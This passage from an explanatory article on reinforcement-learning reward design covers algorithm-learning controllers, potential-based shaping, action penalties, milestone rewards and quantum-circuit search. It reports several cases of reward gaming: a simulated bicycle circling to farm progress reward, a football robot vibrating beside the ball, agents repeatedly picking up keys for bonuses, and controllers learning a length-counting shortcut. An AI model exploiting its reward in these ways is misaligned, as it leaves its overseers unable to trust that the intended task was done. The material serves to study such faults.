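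Zaremba and colleagues hypothesize that the continuous reward makes the environment less stable because it keeps rising for the same correct action as the network becomes more confident. Another possible cause is that the continuous reward conflicts with their other changes. The scaled discount assumes that each remaining digit will bring a reward of 1, and the penalty pushes the Q-values in each state to add up to 1. If the network gives the correct digits a probability of 0.5, the true value of a correct action is about 0.5, and the penalty pulls the estimates away from it. The near-miss reward avoids this conflict because it still gives 1 for a correct digit.

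Neither explanation accounts for why the effect was so much worse on reverse and walk than on the other tasks. Those are the two tasks in which the controller has to move for a while before it writes anything. Giving some reward for every digit, even a wrong one, may lead it to write too early. The experiment can't confirm this, since Zaremba and colleagues report only its training times.

### Frequent luck against rare luck

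Another experiment varied the number base, which changes how often the controller earns a reward by chance. Whatever the head has read, a guess is right about half the time in base 2 and about one time in ten in base 10. Guessing three digits in a row correctly happens once in 8 attempts in base 2 and once in 1,000 in base 10. An untrained controller therefore gets frequent rewards that depend little on its actions when the base is small, and rare rewards that it has probably earned when the base is large. A trained controller gets a reward for every digit in either base.

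Zaremba and colleagues conclude that infrequent but reliable reward is better than frequent but noisy reward. These are their median training times in minutes for each base. For copy, reverse and walk, the base is the number of different symbols.

| Base | Copy | Reverse, feed-forward | Walk, feed-forward | Two-number addition | Three-number addition, easier start | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
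| 2 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 250.0 | 250.0 | invalid |
| 3 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 30.9 | 61.5 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 14.5 | 250.0 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 26.1 | 250.0 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 21.8 | 112.2 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 178.2 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 25.0 | 93.8 | 22.3 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 23.4 | 79.1 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 21.1 | 81.9 | 24.7 |

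The conclusion holds best for base 2. Copying took more than twice as long with two symbols as with three or more. Two-number addition apparently hit the time limit in base 2 but took 30.9 minutes in base 3 and 14.5 in base 4. Reversing was also slower with two or three symbols than with any larger number.

Beyond the smallest bases, the pattern mostly disappears. Copying took about the same time with any alphabet of three or more symbols. Two-number addition was fastest in base 4 and took between 21 and 26 minutes in every larger base, although guessing a digit correctly is less than half as likely in base 10 as in base 4. Walk was slowest with ten symbols, where the reward is most reliable. Three-number addition was fastest in base 3 and reached the limit in bases 4 and 5, which doesn't fit any simple explanation.

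Multiplication shows the opposite trend, taking 6.2 minutes in base 3 and 24.7 in base 10, probably because a larger base also makes the arithmetic harder. Zaremba and colleagues point out that for addition, the controller has to learn 16 pairs of digits in base 4 and 100 in base 10. In the arithmetic tasks, a larger base has one effect that should speed up learning and another that should slow it down, and the experiment can't separate them. Copying and reversing are better tests because they avoid this problem.

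Reward seems to be a poor guide when about half of all guesses earn it, but making lucky guesses rarer than about one in four seems to help little more. This isn't direct evidence about whether to reward each step or the finished task, because a dense reward that checks each action against a known solution is both frequent and reliable.

### Three ways to add

Zaremba and colleagues examined how the trained controllers moved over the grid and found three different correct ways of adding two numbers. The shortest possible route goes down the first column, left, up the second column, left again, and so on, which takes two steps per digit. A head that returned to the top row before each new column would write the same answer but need three steps per digit.

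The reward did not distinguish between such routes because it depended only on the digits. The scaled discount changes only when the controller writes a digit, so with γ at 1, extra steps between digits carried no penalty. Unlike the abacus agent, the tape controllers could use a second procedure, and they did. The procedures they found were correct, but nobody had specified which ones they should learn.

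### Reversing a string by counting

On the reverse task, some controllers learned a procedure that wasn't correct in general. The intended rule needs only two states, one for moving right until the marker "r" and one for moving left and writing. A controller with a large memory could instead use a separate state for each step to the right and turn round after a number of steps that was typical in training. This gives the right answer on new strings of the lengths it had trained on, so an ordinary test with such strings wouldn't reveal the error.

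Zaremba and colleagues trained controllers on strings of up to ten symbols, tested them on longer ones, and compared each network's internal state at each step with its states at all the other steps. The feed-forward controller's states formed two clear blocks, one for each direction of travel. In the LSTMs the blocks were blurred, and more so in the larger one. The LSTMs' choice of direction also became less certain beyond the lengths used in training. This could not happen to the feed-forward controller because it had no means of counting.

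The reward couldn't have prevented it either. On the training strings, a controller that counts and one that looks for the marker write the same digits and earn the same return. Neither partial credit nor a reward for each correct move would separate them, because their moves are also the same. Distinguishing the two rules would require longer strings or a controller that can't count.

This is why Zaremba and colleagues blame the controller and not the reward or Q-learning. In separate experiments, they supplied the correct action at every step so the controller did not have to find it by trial and error, but the length-dependent rule still appeared. On problems with thousands of digits, accuracy on the harder tasks also declined in much the same way with or without the supplied actions. The effect of controller size also suggests that the controller is at fault. With plain Q-learning, the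 success rate for copying fell from 90% with 200 units to 60% with 400 and 30% with 600. For two-number addition, the rates were 70%, 70% and 10%.

The argument is convincing for failures on very long inputs, but it explains less about whether a controller learns a task at all. The training method clearly mattered there, since changing the discount alone took multiplication at 100 digits from 0% to 100%. Zaremba also tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on five copying and reversing tasks. An ordinary LSTM controller learned two of them. It learned all five after he added a direct path for copying input symbols to the memory and the output, but it still could not learn long addition, even in base 3. On sorting, the controller reached reasonable performance with an improvised method that relied heavily on its internal memory.

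### Length generalization in later work

Later research supports giving a network a memory it can move over, such as a tape. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that in a 2023 benchmark by Delétang and colleagues, only a recurrent network with a tape could handle longer inputs in binary addition. A recurrent network with a stack managed reversal, and none of the networks solved binary multiplication. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that transformers, the networks behind most language models, reach only two to seven times the training length on arithmetic with special number formats and written-out working, and that their accuracy drops quickly as the numbers grow.

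Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, give one reason the external tape matters. A model with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of internal states. If it reads the problem once and then produces the whole answer, it can give only a limited number of different answers, but there are infinitely many possible sums. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't remove this limit if the model can't go back and read them. When such models could move pointers over an external memory, those trained on additions of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers.

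Malach and colleagues trained these models on worked examples that contained every command and observation, so the models didn't have to find the steps by trial and error. Papazov and colleagues also trained small controllers on a grid this way. The controllers learned from records of what an expert program read, wrote and did next, without seeing its internal states. For decimal addition, they learned from 250 records, with numbers of at most three digits. They then correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, including pairs made of one repeated digit, which had exposed the weakness of the Neural GPU. For decimal multiplication, the controllers needed 10,000 records and reached 1,000 digits, the length at which all of Zaremba's multiplication controllers had failed.

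They could also determine whether a controller had learned the target procedure. They extracted finite automata from the trained networks and proved that these automata behave exactly like the expert program on inputs of any length. For the networks themselves, the proof depends on further assumptions, which they checked by experiment.

Papazov and colleagues argue that a reward for correct output is not enough in general. They rely on Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. The theorem covers all computable functions at once, so it doesn't rule out learning addition this way. Papazov and colleagues also make an exception for training with a helpful curriculum, which Zaremba and colleagues used. Expert records also have a drawback, since a learner that copies one expert's moves won't come up with three ways of adding.

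The newer results also weaken the argument that the controller was at fault. Papazov and colleagues got the same extreme length generalization in binary arithmetic with GRUs, the type of network that Zaremba and colleagues used by default. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2015 controllers worked in base 10 and couldn't write on their input grid. But a GRU can evidently learn a rule that holds for thousands of digits, which suggests that the earlier failures on long inputs came partly from the training examples and the layout of the task.

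## Paying for progress towards a goal: the bicycle that rode in circles

A tape controller that reads the right symbols can earn a reward within two or three steps. An agent that has to travel to a distant place may need hundreds of steps, and an untrained one will almost never get there by chance. An obvious remedy is to give a progress reward for every step that brings the agent closer. In a well-known experiment with a simulated bicycle, an agent trained with this reward learned to ride in circles.

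### Balancing first, then riding to a goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to balance it while riding to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each reward or penalty over its recent actions.

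The agent learned to balance without a progress reward. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explains that the agent's only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. It sensed the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Across 40 agents, learning took about 500 falls on average, and training stopped once an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds.

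One penalty at the end of each attempt was enough to teach balancing because an untrained rider soon falls, so the penalty comes shortly after the actions that caused it. Reaching a goal is much harder to learn this way. The longest of the first 151 rides in the balancing task covered 7 metres, while the goal in the 1998 study was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024).

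Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they didn't penalize it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that their reward function rewarded this.

On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 100 metres further away during the other. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, ten laps earned as much as riding the full kilometre to the goal. Riding straight would have earned about three times as much per metre, but only until the bicycle reached the goal, whereas circling could continue indefinitely. A rider that had only just learned to balance may also have found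 circling before the straight route.

Some retellings change the details. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle that rode in small circles and collected unlimited reward for moving near the goal without reaching it. In the original passage, the circles were large and surrounded the starting point, so the agent earned its reward far from the goal.

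The agent's behaviour also depended on the learning methods of the time. The 2024 bicycle paper reports that later researchers, using newer algorithms, found the added rewards unnecessary.

Forbes and colleagues also retell a football example from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). It resembles Murphy's example of an agent that keeps touching the ball. A robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. Each new touch earned a reward, and losing contact brought no penalty. Like the bicycle, the robot could return to an earlier situation and earn the same reward again.

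### A reward that cancels over every loop

Ng and colleagues' solution is to assign each state a score, called its potential and written Φ(s), and to pay the agent for changes in that score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and loses the same amount if it returns. For the footballer, the potential could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the footballer would then gain 1 when it touches the ball and lose 1 when it breaks contact, so vibrating would earn nothing overall.

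Klassen illustrates the idea with an agent that can move right or left along a row of four states, called A, B, C and D here, with a goal beyond D. Each move between the four states gives a reward of −1, and moving from D to the goal gives 100. One version adds a bonus of 3 for each move right between A and D. The other uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states, and 9 for the goal. The totals below use γ = 1.

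| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving right | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right, between A and D | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| A to D and back to A | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| A directly to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops from A to D and back, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

With the plain bonus, every loop adds 3 to the total, so the agent can always do better by delaying the goal. With the potential, every loop subtracts 6, as in the original task. Both routes to the goal score 9 more than they originally did, so the direct route still scores 60 more than the other.

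Discounting can hide the fault in the plain bonus, so the same bonus can be safe at one discount factor and harmful at another. At γ = 0.99, an agent at D would collect about 49 by shuttling between C and D forever, which is less than the 100 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.999, it would collect about 499, so shuttling would be the better choice.

The γ in the formula matters too. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from B to C and back. If the added reward were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would gain 3 and then lose 3, but the loss would count for only 2.7 because it comes one step later. The agent would gain 0.3 on every round trip. With the correct formula, the two rewards are 2.4 and −3.3, for a discounted total of −0.57.

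Over a whole episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the first and last remain. After N steps, the added rewards come to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. The first state doesn't depend on the agent's choices. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to zero, and every possible behaviour receives the same total of −Φ(s₀).

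Many benchmarks now penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation defines the reward at each step as the decrease in the agent's distance from the goal since the previous step, multiplied by a constant. Without discounting, the rewards over one lap of a circle would sum to zero.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof starts from the equation for the best possible return after taking action a in state s:

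Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E means the average over the states that might come next. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same kind of equation for a task whose reward is r + F. The best return in the shaped task is therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays so.

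Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary, in a limited sense. Apart from positive linear changes to the rewards, such as doubling all of them, any other kind of added reward will make a worse policy look best in some task. Another kind of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. A bonus for moving right would be harmless in Klassen's example if the agent couldn't move left. But a designer who uses one has to know enough about the task to rule out the possibility that it favors a worse policy.

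Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to other kinds of bonus. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method for turning a bonus that depends on the agent's actions into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that with this method the guarantee holds only for the first action of an attempt. Their alternative gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training, which restores the original task but also removes the help.

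The guarantee limits what potential-based shaping can do to teach an algorithm. On the addition machine, for example, if the designer rewards any correct sum and penalizes each action, the shortcut of leaving the carry mark up is better than school addition. No choice of potential can change that. Shaping can help an agent find the best policy, but if the target procedure isn't the best policy under the original reward, the designer has to change that reward.

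### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can obtain from it. Every correct action then has a long-run value of zero, and every wrong one has a negative value. In practice the designer has to estimate the potential, because knowing these returns would mean having already solved the task.

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a square grid, where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They also tried half that potential.

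In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues divided the job into five equal stages and assumed the agent was halfway through its current one. After n flags, the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps for the whole job. If t were 40, the potential would start at −36 and rise by 8 with each flag. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping helped the agent learn this kind of task faster. A potential of the same form could be used for an algorithm with a fixed list of steps, with completed steps in place of flags.

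### What happens when an episode ends

After the sum cancels, the potential of the last state remains, and the agent can often influence where its attempt ends. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 10 and another gives 8, with potentials of 0 and 5. Without discounting, and leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, the agent would receive 10 at the first exit and 13 at the second, so it would choose the worse one. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this must also be done when the program stops an attempt after a fixed number of steps.

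The abacus agent's movement rewards followed part of this recipe. With γ = 1 and a fixed target, each movement reward equals the change in a potential, defined as −0.1 times the finger's distance from the target.

The reward stops matching the change in potential when the target moves. Suppose the finger reaches the right position, the agent makes a correct slide, and the next target is four steps away. The potential falls from 0 to −0.4, but the program doesn't subtract this drop from the reward. It then gives the agent up to 0.40 for closing the new distance. The agent can't exploit this by moving the target back and forth, because each new target depends on the next correct step in the reference solution, and a wrong slide or submission ends the episode.

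The program also doesn't set the potential to zero after a mistake, which changes the agent's incentives. In the worst case from the abacus section, where the next correct slide comes after 31 finger movements, the movement rewards widen the gap between a successful slide and a deliberate mistake from 0.45 to 3.55.

A proper potential would start at −3.1. A mistake would return it to zero, giving the agent 3.10 and a total of 2.05 instead of −1.05. The successful attempt would still earn 2.50, so the gap would again be 0.45. Movement rewards on the abacus therefore make quitting less attractive only because they depart from Ng and colleagues' formula. This happens to help here, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

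### Why safe shaping may not speed up learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning with a table of estimates, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. Given the same experiences, a learner that starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping rewards is equivalent to one that receives no shaping but starts with each estimate equal to the potential of its state.

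In Klassen's example, with γ = 1, B has a potential of 3 and C a potential of 6. On the move from B to C, the first learner receives −1 plus the difference in potential, 3. Its old estimates are zero, so its error is 2. The second learner receives −1 and moves from a state it valued at 3 to one it values at 6, so its error is also 2, and both learners correct their estimates by the same amount. Wiewiora shows by induction that their corrections stay equal at every later step. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under any method that depends only on the differences between estimates, including the usual one of taking the best action with occasional random ones.

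The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent overwrites as it learns. A bad guess can't change the best policy, but it can make that policy very slow to find. For a small task where the agent stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly. This is harder with a neural network, so shaping rewards may still be useful there.

Müller and Kudenko show how much the agent's starting estimates matter, even with an ideal potential. In a 25 × 25 grid, they used the best possible return from each state as its potential, so correct moves earned a reward of exactly zero and wrong moves earned less. When the estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but left some instability, because an untried action looked as good as a correct one. A small change in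 the starting value removed the instability. The paper gives the new value as 0.01, although its argument implies a number just below zero.

Their remedy for other tasks is to shift the potential by a constant. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones adds b to every reward except those for ending the episode. With b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual reward per step, an ordinary step that makes no progress leaves the estimate roughly where it started. Progress tends to raise the estimate, and steps in the wrong direction tend to lower it.

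The shift creates a problem at the end of an episode. If γ is 0.99, each action carries a penalty of 0.05 and the estimates start at zero, then b is 0.05 and the shift is −5. Since the final potential must be zero, the agent receives an extra 5 whenever an episode ends. On the abacus, this would include episodes that end with a wrong slide. The best policy would be the same in the long run, because continuing forever at 0.05 more per step is also worth 5. Early in training, however, the agent would receive a large reward for a mistake. Müller and Kudenko warn that the method is less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the agent reaches.

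Even an unshifted potential can reward a move away from the goal. Suppose the bicycle's potential were minus its distance from the goal in metres, with γ at 0.99. At 1,000 metres, staying in place would earn a reward of 10, moving 5 metres further away about 5, and moving 5 metres closer about 15. These rewards rank the moves correctly, and the discounted total over an endless ride would be 1,000 whatever the bicycle did. But an agent whose estimates start at zero would rate a wrong move it had tried above any move it hadn't. Müller and Kudenko, building on earlier work, show that any potential that varies smoothly will give some small moves a reward with the wrong sign.

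Potential-based shaping has a different limitation when used with policy-gradient methods. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) states that it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The shaping rewards again cancel. From state s onwards, they total −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes, provided that the final potential is zero, so they don't favour any action.

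For example, suppose an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, and they lead to returns of 12 and 10. In a simple policy with one adjustable number, the first action produces an update of +6 and the second −5, so the average is 0.5 in favour of the better action. If the potential is 11, the returns become 1 and −1, and both updates are 0.5, which removes the noise. If the potential is −50, the returns become 62 and 60, and the updates are +31 and −30. The average is still 0.5, but the updates are so much noisier that a learner would need far more attempts to detect it.

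This may help explain why the abacus agent did better without movement rewards. Ignoring discounting, if an agent always reaches its target, the movement rewards add up to the same amount on any route, so they don't indicate which route is best and might add noise. The explanation is tentative because the abacus rewards weren't a true potential, PPO uses its critic to estimate part of the return instead of adding up every reward, and the improvement may be partly luck.

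### Rewards for milestones

Designers often reward a few milestones instead of measuring progress at every step. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai et al., 2022) analysed milestones that an agent can pass only once per episode. It found that such rewards reduce the computation needed to find a way to the goal, but that the agent may miss the shortest path when several paths lead there.

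Milestone rewards speed up learning because value has fewer steps to spread. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and the learner updates every state once per round, so the value of a reward spreads back one state per round. If only the goal is rewarded, the first state has no value until the 20th round. Adding a milestone reward every five steps gives every state a value after five rounds, and the agent can then head for the next milestone.

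The loss is also easy to reproduce. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A four-step route is then worth 0.73 and an eight-step route 0.48. Adding a milestone reward of 0.5 at the fourth step of the longer route raises its value to 0.84, so the agent takes it. Potential-based shaping would cancel the milestone reward by the end of the route, so the shorter route would still be worth more.

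A designer teaching an algorithm may want the agent to favour the longer route. A one-time reward for removing the carry mark could make school addition earn more than the shortcut that leaves the mark in place. The designer would have to make sure the agent couldn't collect the reward again by putting the mark back, and that the reward was larger than what the agent lost by taking the extra actions.

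Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied milestone rewards written by language models. In most of their experiments, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, and it wrote a short program to calculate the rewards for training agents with PPO. The main tasks took place on small grids, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The two most common faults were misunderstanding the information that the task provided and what they call reward flooding, where bonuses build up although the agent doesn't complete the task.

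An agent can collect some bonuses only once and others repeatedly. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.2 each time it picks up a key, and it can drop the key and pick it up again. At γ = 0.99, repeating this indefinitely gives a discounted return of about 10, compared with 1 for a typical goal reward. Rewarding only the first pickup removes this loop, and the reward programs could do this because they could keep a record during each episode. Wang and colleagues note that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Bonuses at every step are riskier because the agent can earn more by prolonging the episode than by finishing the task.

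To repair faulty rewards, they trained an agent briefly, checked its results, and sent the model's program back to it with a diagnosis. One check was for high reward combined with a low success rate. They allowed up to three rounds of this before the full training. On a key-and-door task in an 8 × 8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time without added rewards and 97.6 percent with the revised ones. On another task, the success rate was 31.2 percent with the model's first attempt and 86.7 percent after revision, though results varied widely between runs.

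Added rewards helped much less where agents could already succeed without them. On a smaller 5 × 5 version of the key-and-door task, agents reached 99.8 percent with no added rewards, 85.3 percent with the first version of the rewards and 99.7 percent with the revised version. On a task where agents had to cross a gap in lava, the figures were 64.4, 38.2 and 54.4 percent, so even the revised rewards seem to have done some harm.

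The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Much of the improvement remained when the model received a fixed list of common faults instead of a diagnosis of its own program. Wang and colleagues then compared writing a single reward program with revising one, giving the models the same guidance in both cases. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Using four model calls to produce a set of candidate programs was also competitive, with the same total number of training episodes.

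## Charging for every action: maze search and shorter quantum circuits

Progress rewards and milestones require the designer to know roughly where the goal lies. An action penalty doesn't. For some learners, it is enough to turn a hopeless search into a quick one, even though the penalty is the same for good and bad actions and so seems to give no information about which way to go.

Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent with no knowledge of its surroundings could need exponentially many steps to find a goal, even when its actions always had the same effects. They thought that only a better learning method could prevent this. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that a simpler change is enough, either penalizing the agent for each action or changing its initial value estimates.

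### Why a flat cost leads to new actions

Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at zero and gets a reward only at the goal. Until it reaches the goal, every reward and the value of every next state are zero, so its estimates don't change. All actions stay tied, and the agent chooses among them at random. If it broke ties by a fixed rule instead, it could repeat the same useless move forever.

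Now suppose each action gives a reward of −1. Once the agent has tried an action, its estimate drops to −1 or lower, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 0. Since the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it prefers actions it hasn't yet tried in that state. The table of estimates therefore becomes a rough record of where the agent has been. If the agent keeps returning to a familiar area, the estimates there fall further, until a route out has a higher estimate.

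A corridor shows how much this matters. In each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. To advance n times in a row at random, the agent must first advance n − 1 times and then take one more step, which succeeds half the time and otherwise sends it back to begin again. If Eₙ is the average number of steps, then

Eₙ = 2(Eₙ₋₁ + 1) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

For a corridor of 20 moves, this comes to 2,097,150 steps. By then the agent has learned only the last move, and it needs about another million steps to return to the position before that move.

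With a reward of −1 per action, no discount and a learning rate of 1, the same agent reaches the end in about 325 steps, even if every tie goes to the action that sends it back. If every tie goes to the forward action, it takes 20 steps. In a corridor of ten moves, the agent takes 90 steps if every tie sends it back, while random play takes 2,046 on average.

*Exploration with and without a Map*, a 1993 workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons, gives the general bound for this form of Q-learning. With n states, the number of steps to the goal grows at most in proportion to n³. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) states the bound as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which explains why the corridor, with only two actions per position, is easier than the worst case.

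The n³ bound is also the best any method can guarantee if it doesn't know what an action does before trying it. Koenig and Simmons construct a chain in which each state has one action leading forward and others leading back to every earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,540 for 21 states.

An agent that builds a map as it explores can still do much better in some environments. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can take 62,475 steps or more, while a version that uses a map to follow the shortest known path to its next untried action never takes more than 3,974.

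Changing the starting estimates has a similar effect, as Wiewiora's link between shaping and initial values suggests. If the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 1, the estimate for an action that doesn't reach the goal drops to 0.9 after one try. Untried actions again look better, even though no action is penalized.

These results depend on conditions that many learning problems don't meet. The agent must recognize exactly which state it is in, its actions must always have the same effects, and it must be able to get from any state to any other. It also keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. A neural network doesn't keep its estimates separate, so lowering the value of one tried action may lower the value of untried ones too. The bound covers only the first arrival at the goal, when the agent may still not know the shortest route. *Complexity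 Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) presents a two-way version of Q-learning that finds the best routes from all states without raising the order of the bound.

A policy-gradient method such as PPO benefits much less from a fixed penalty per action, because failed attempts that run to the same step limit all receive the same total penalty. The action penalty therefore probably didn't push the abacus agent towards untried actions the way it would push a tabular Q-learner.

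### How large the rewards should be

Sowerby and colleagues compared a penalty of 1 per step with a reward of 1 at the goal, on a chain of 60 states with the agent starting at one end and the goal at the other. They measured how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy rather than how much reward it collected, since a reward function can give more reward without teaching the intended behaviour any faster. The agent learned faster with the penalty than with the goal reward, and combining the two worked about as well as the penalty alone.

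They explain such differences partly by the action gap, meaning how much better the best action is than the second best. A wide gap makes the best action easier to identify from rough estimates. With a discount factor of 0.95, the narrowest gap on the chain was 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step cost and 0.0509 for the combination.

The first two figures differ by a factor of 20, but this is only a difference of scale and can't explain why the step cost makes the first search so much shorter. A goal reward of 20 would give the same gap as the step cost, but an agent with all its estimates at zero would still wander at random until it found the goal. The gap may matter once the agent has some experience.

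Sowerby and colleagues also tested subgoals, placing one at every third state, 19 in all. When the agent received −0.7 at each subgoal and −1 at the other states before the goal, it learned more slowly than with no subgoals. With subgoal rewards that rose as the agent neared the goal, it learned much faster than in either of those cases. Discounting makes the final goal's reward count for little in states far from it, and rising subgoal rewards give the agent a nearer reason to move forward.

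Giving a reward at every state could speed up learning further, but only if the designer chose the rewards well. In the successful version, every reward before the goal was negative, so the agent could not gain by delaying. Another dense reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse.

Sowerby and colleagues chose these numbers using linear programming, a standard optimization method, with the target policy and the effects of every action as inputs. For most tasks, the designer would have to solve the problem first to provide these inputs. A designer teaching a known algorithm already has them, but there may be far too many states for the calculation.

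### When a discount makes a trap acceptable

The assumption that the agent can always recover from a mistake fails for a robot that can fall down a staircase. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies cases like this, where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. It shows that a penalty for each action, without discounting, guarantees a plan that reaches the goal, if one exists. With discounting, neither the penalty for each action nor the reward at the goal guarantees this.

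For example, suppose a robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a route of 5 steps past a staircase. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a robot that falls keeps receiving −1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward is −8.78 for the safe route, −4.10 for the short route without a fall, and −10 for a fall. Compared with the safe route, the short route is 4.68 better if the robot stays upright and only 1.22 worse if it falls. The best policy under this reward therefore takes the short route even if the chance of falling is 79 percent.

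A discounted reward at the goal gives exactly the same threshold. At a discount factor of 0.99, the acceptable risk drops to about 14 percent. Without discounting, the penalty for a fall is unlimited, so the agent takes the safe route however small the risk on the other.

Koenig and Liu describe a discounting agent as optimistic about uncertain outcomes, because it gives extra weight to the chance of finishing early. They also show how to remove the problem by deleting certain states before planning. In a task like long addition, where a wrong digit may be impossible to correct, a discount could likewise make a quick but unreliable procedure score higher than a slower one that always works.

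### Looking for the shortest quantum circuit

After an agent has found the goal, a penalty for each action also makes it look for a shorter route. *AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to build quantum circuits with as few CNOT gates as possible. A CNOT gate acts on two qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and flips the second if the first is 1. It makes more errors than single-qubit gates, so using fewer of them makes the circuit more reliable.

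A square table of zeros and ones can describe any circuit made only of CNOT gates. Each gate adds one row of the table to another, with 1 + 1 = 0. The agent starts from the table of the desired circuit and adds rows until only the diagonal contains ones. Its moves in reverse order form a circuit that does the same job as the desired one. The process resembles the row-by-row elimination students use to solve systems of equations, but finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

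AlphaCNOT combines two neural networks with a tree search, which tries possible sequences before each move. Cossio and colleagues considered a reward of 1 for the finished table and 0 for everything else. They expected an untrained agent never to finish by chance, so they first rewarded it according to how many entries differed from the finished table. They worried that this would teach the agent to reduce the number of wrong entries at every move, even when a shorter solution required the number to rise for a while.

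Their solution was a mixed reward. When any two qubits could interact, the agent trained with the distance reward for the first half of the steps and the simple reward for the rest. The discount factor was 0.99, so the simple reward still favoured short circuits.

The table gives the average number of gates on 100 random circuits, for four to eight qubits. GreedyGE is a hand-written greedy method.

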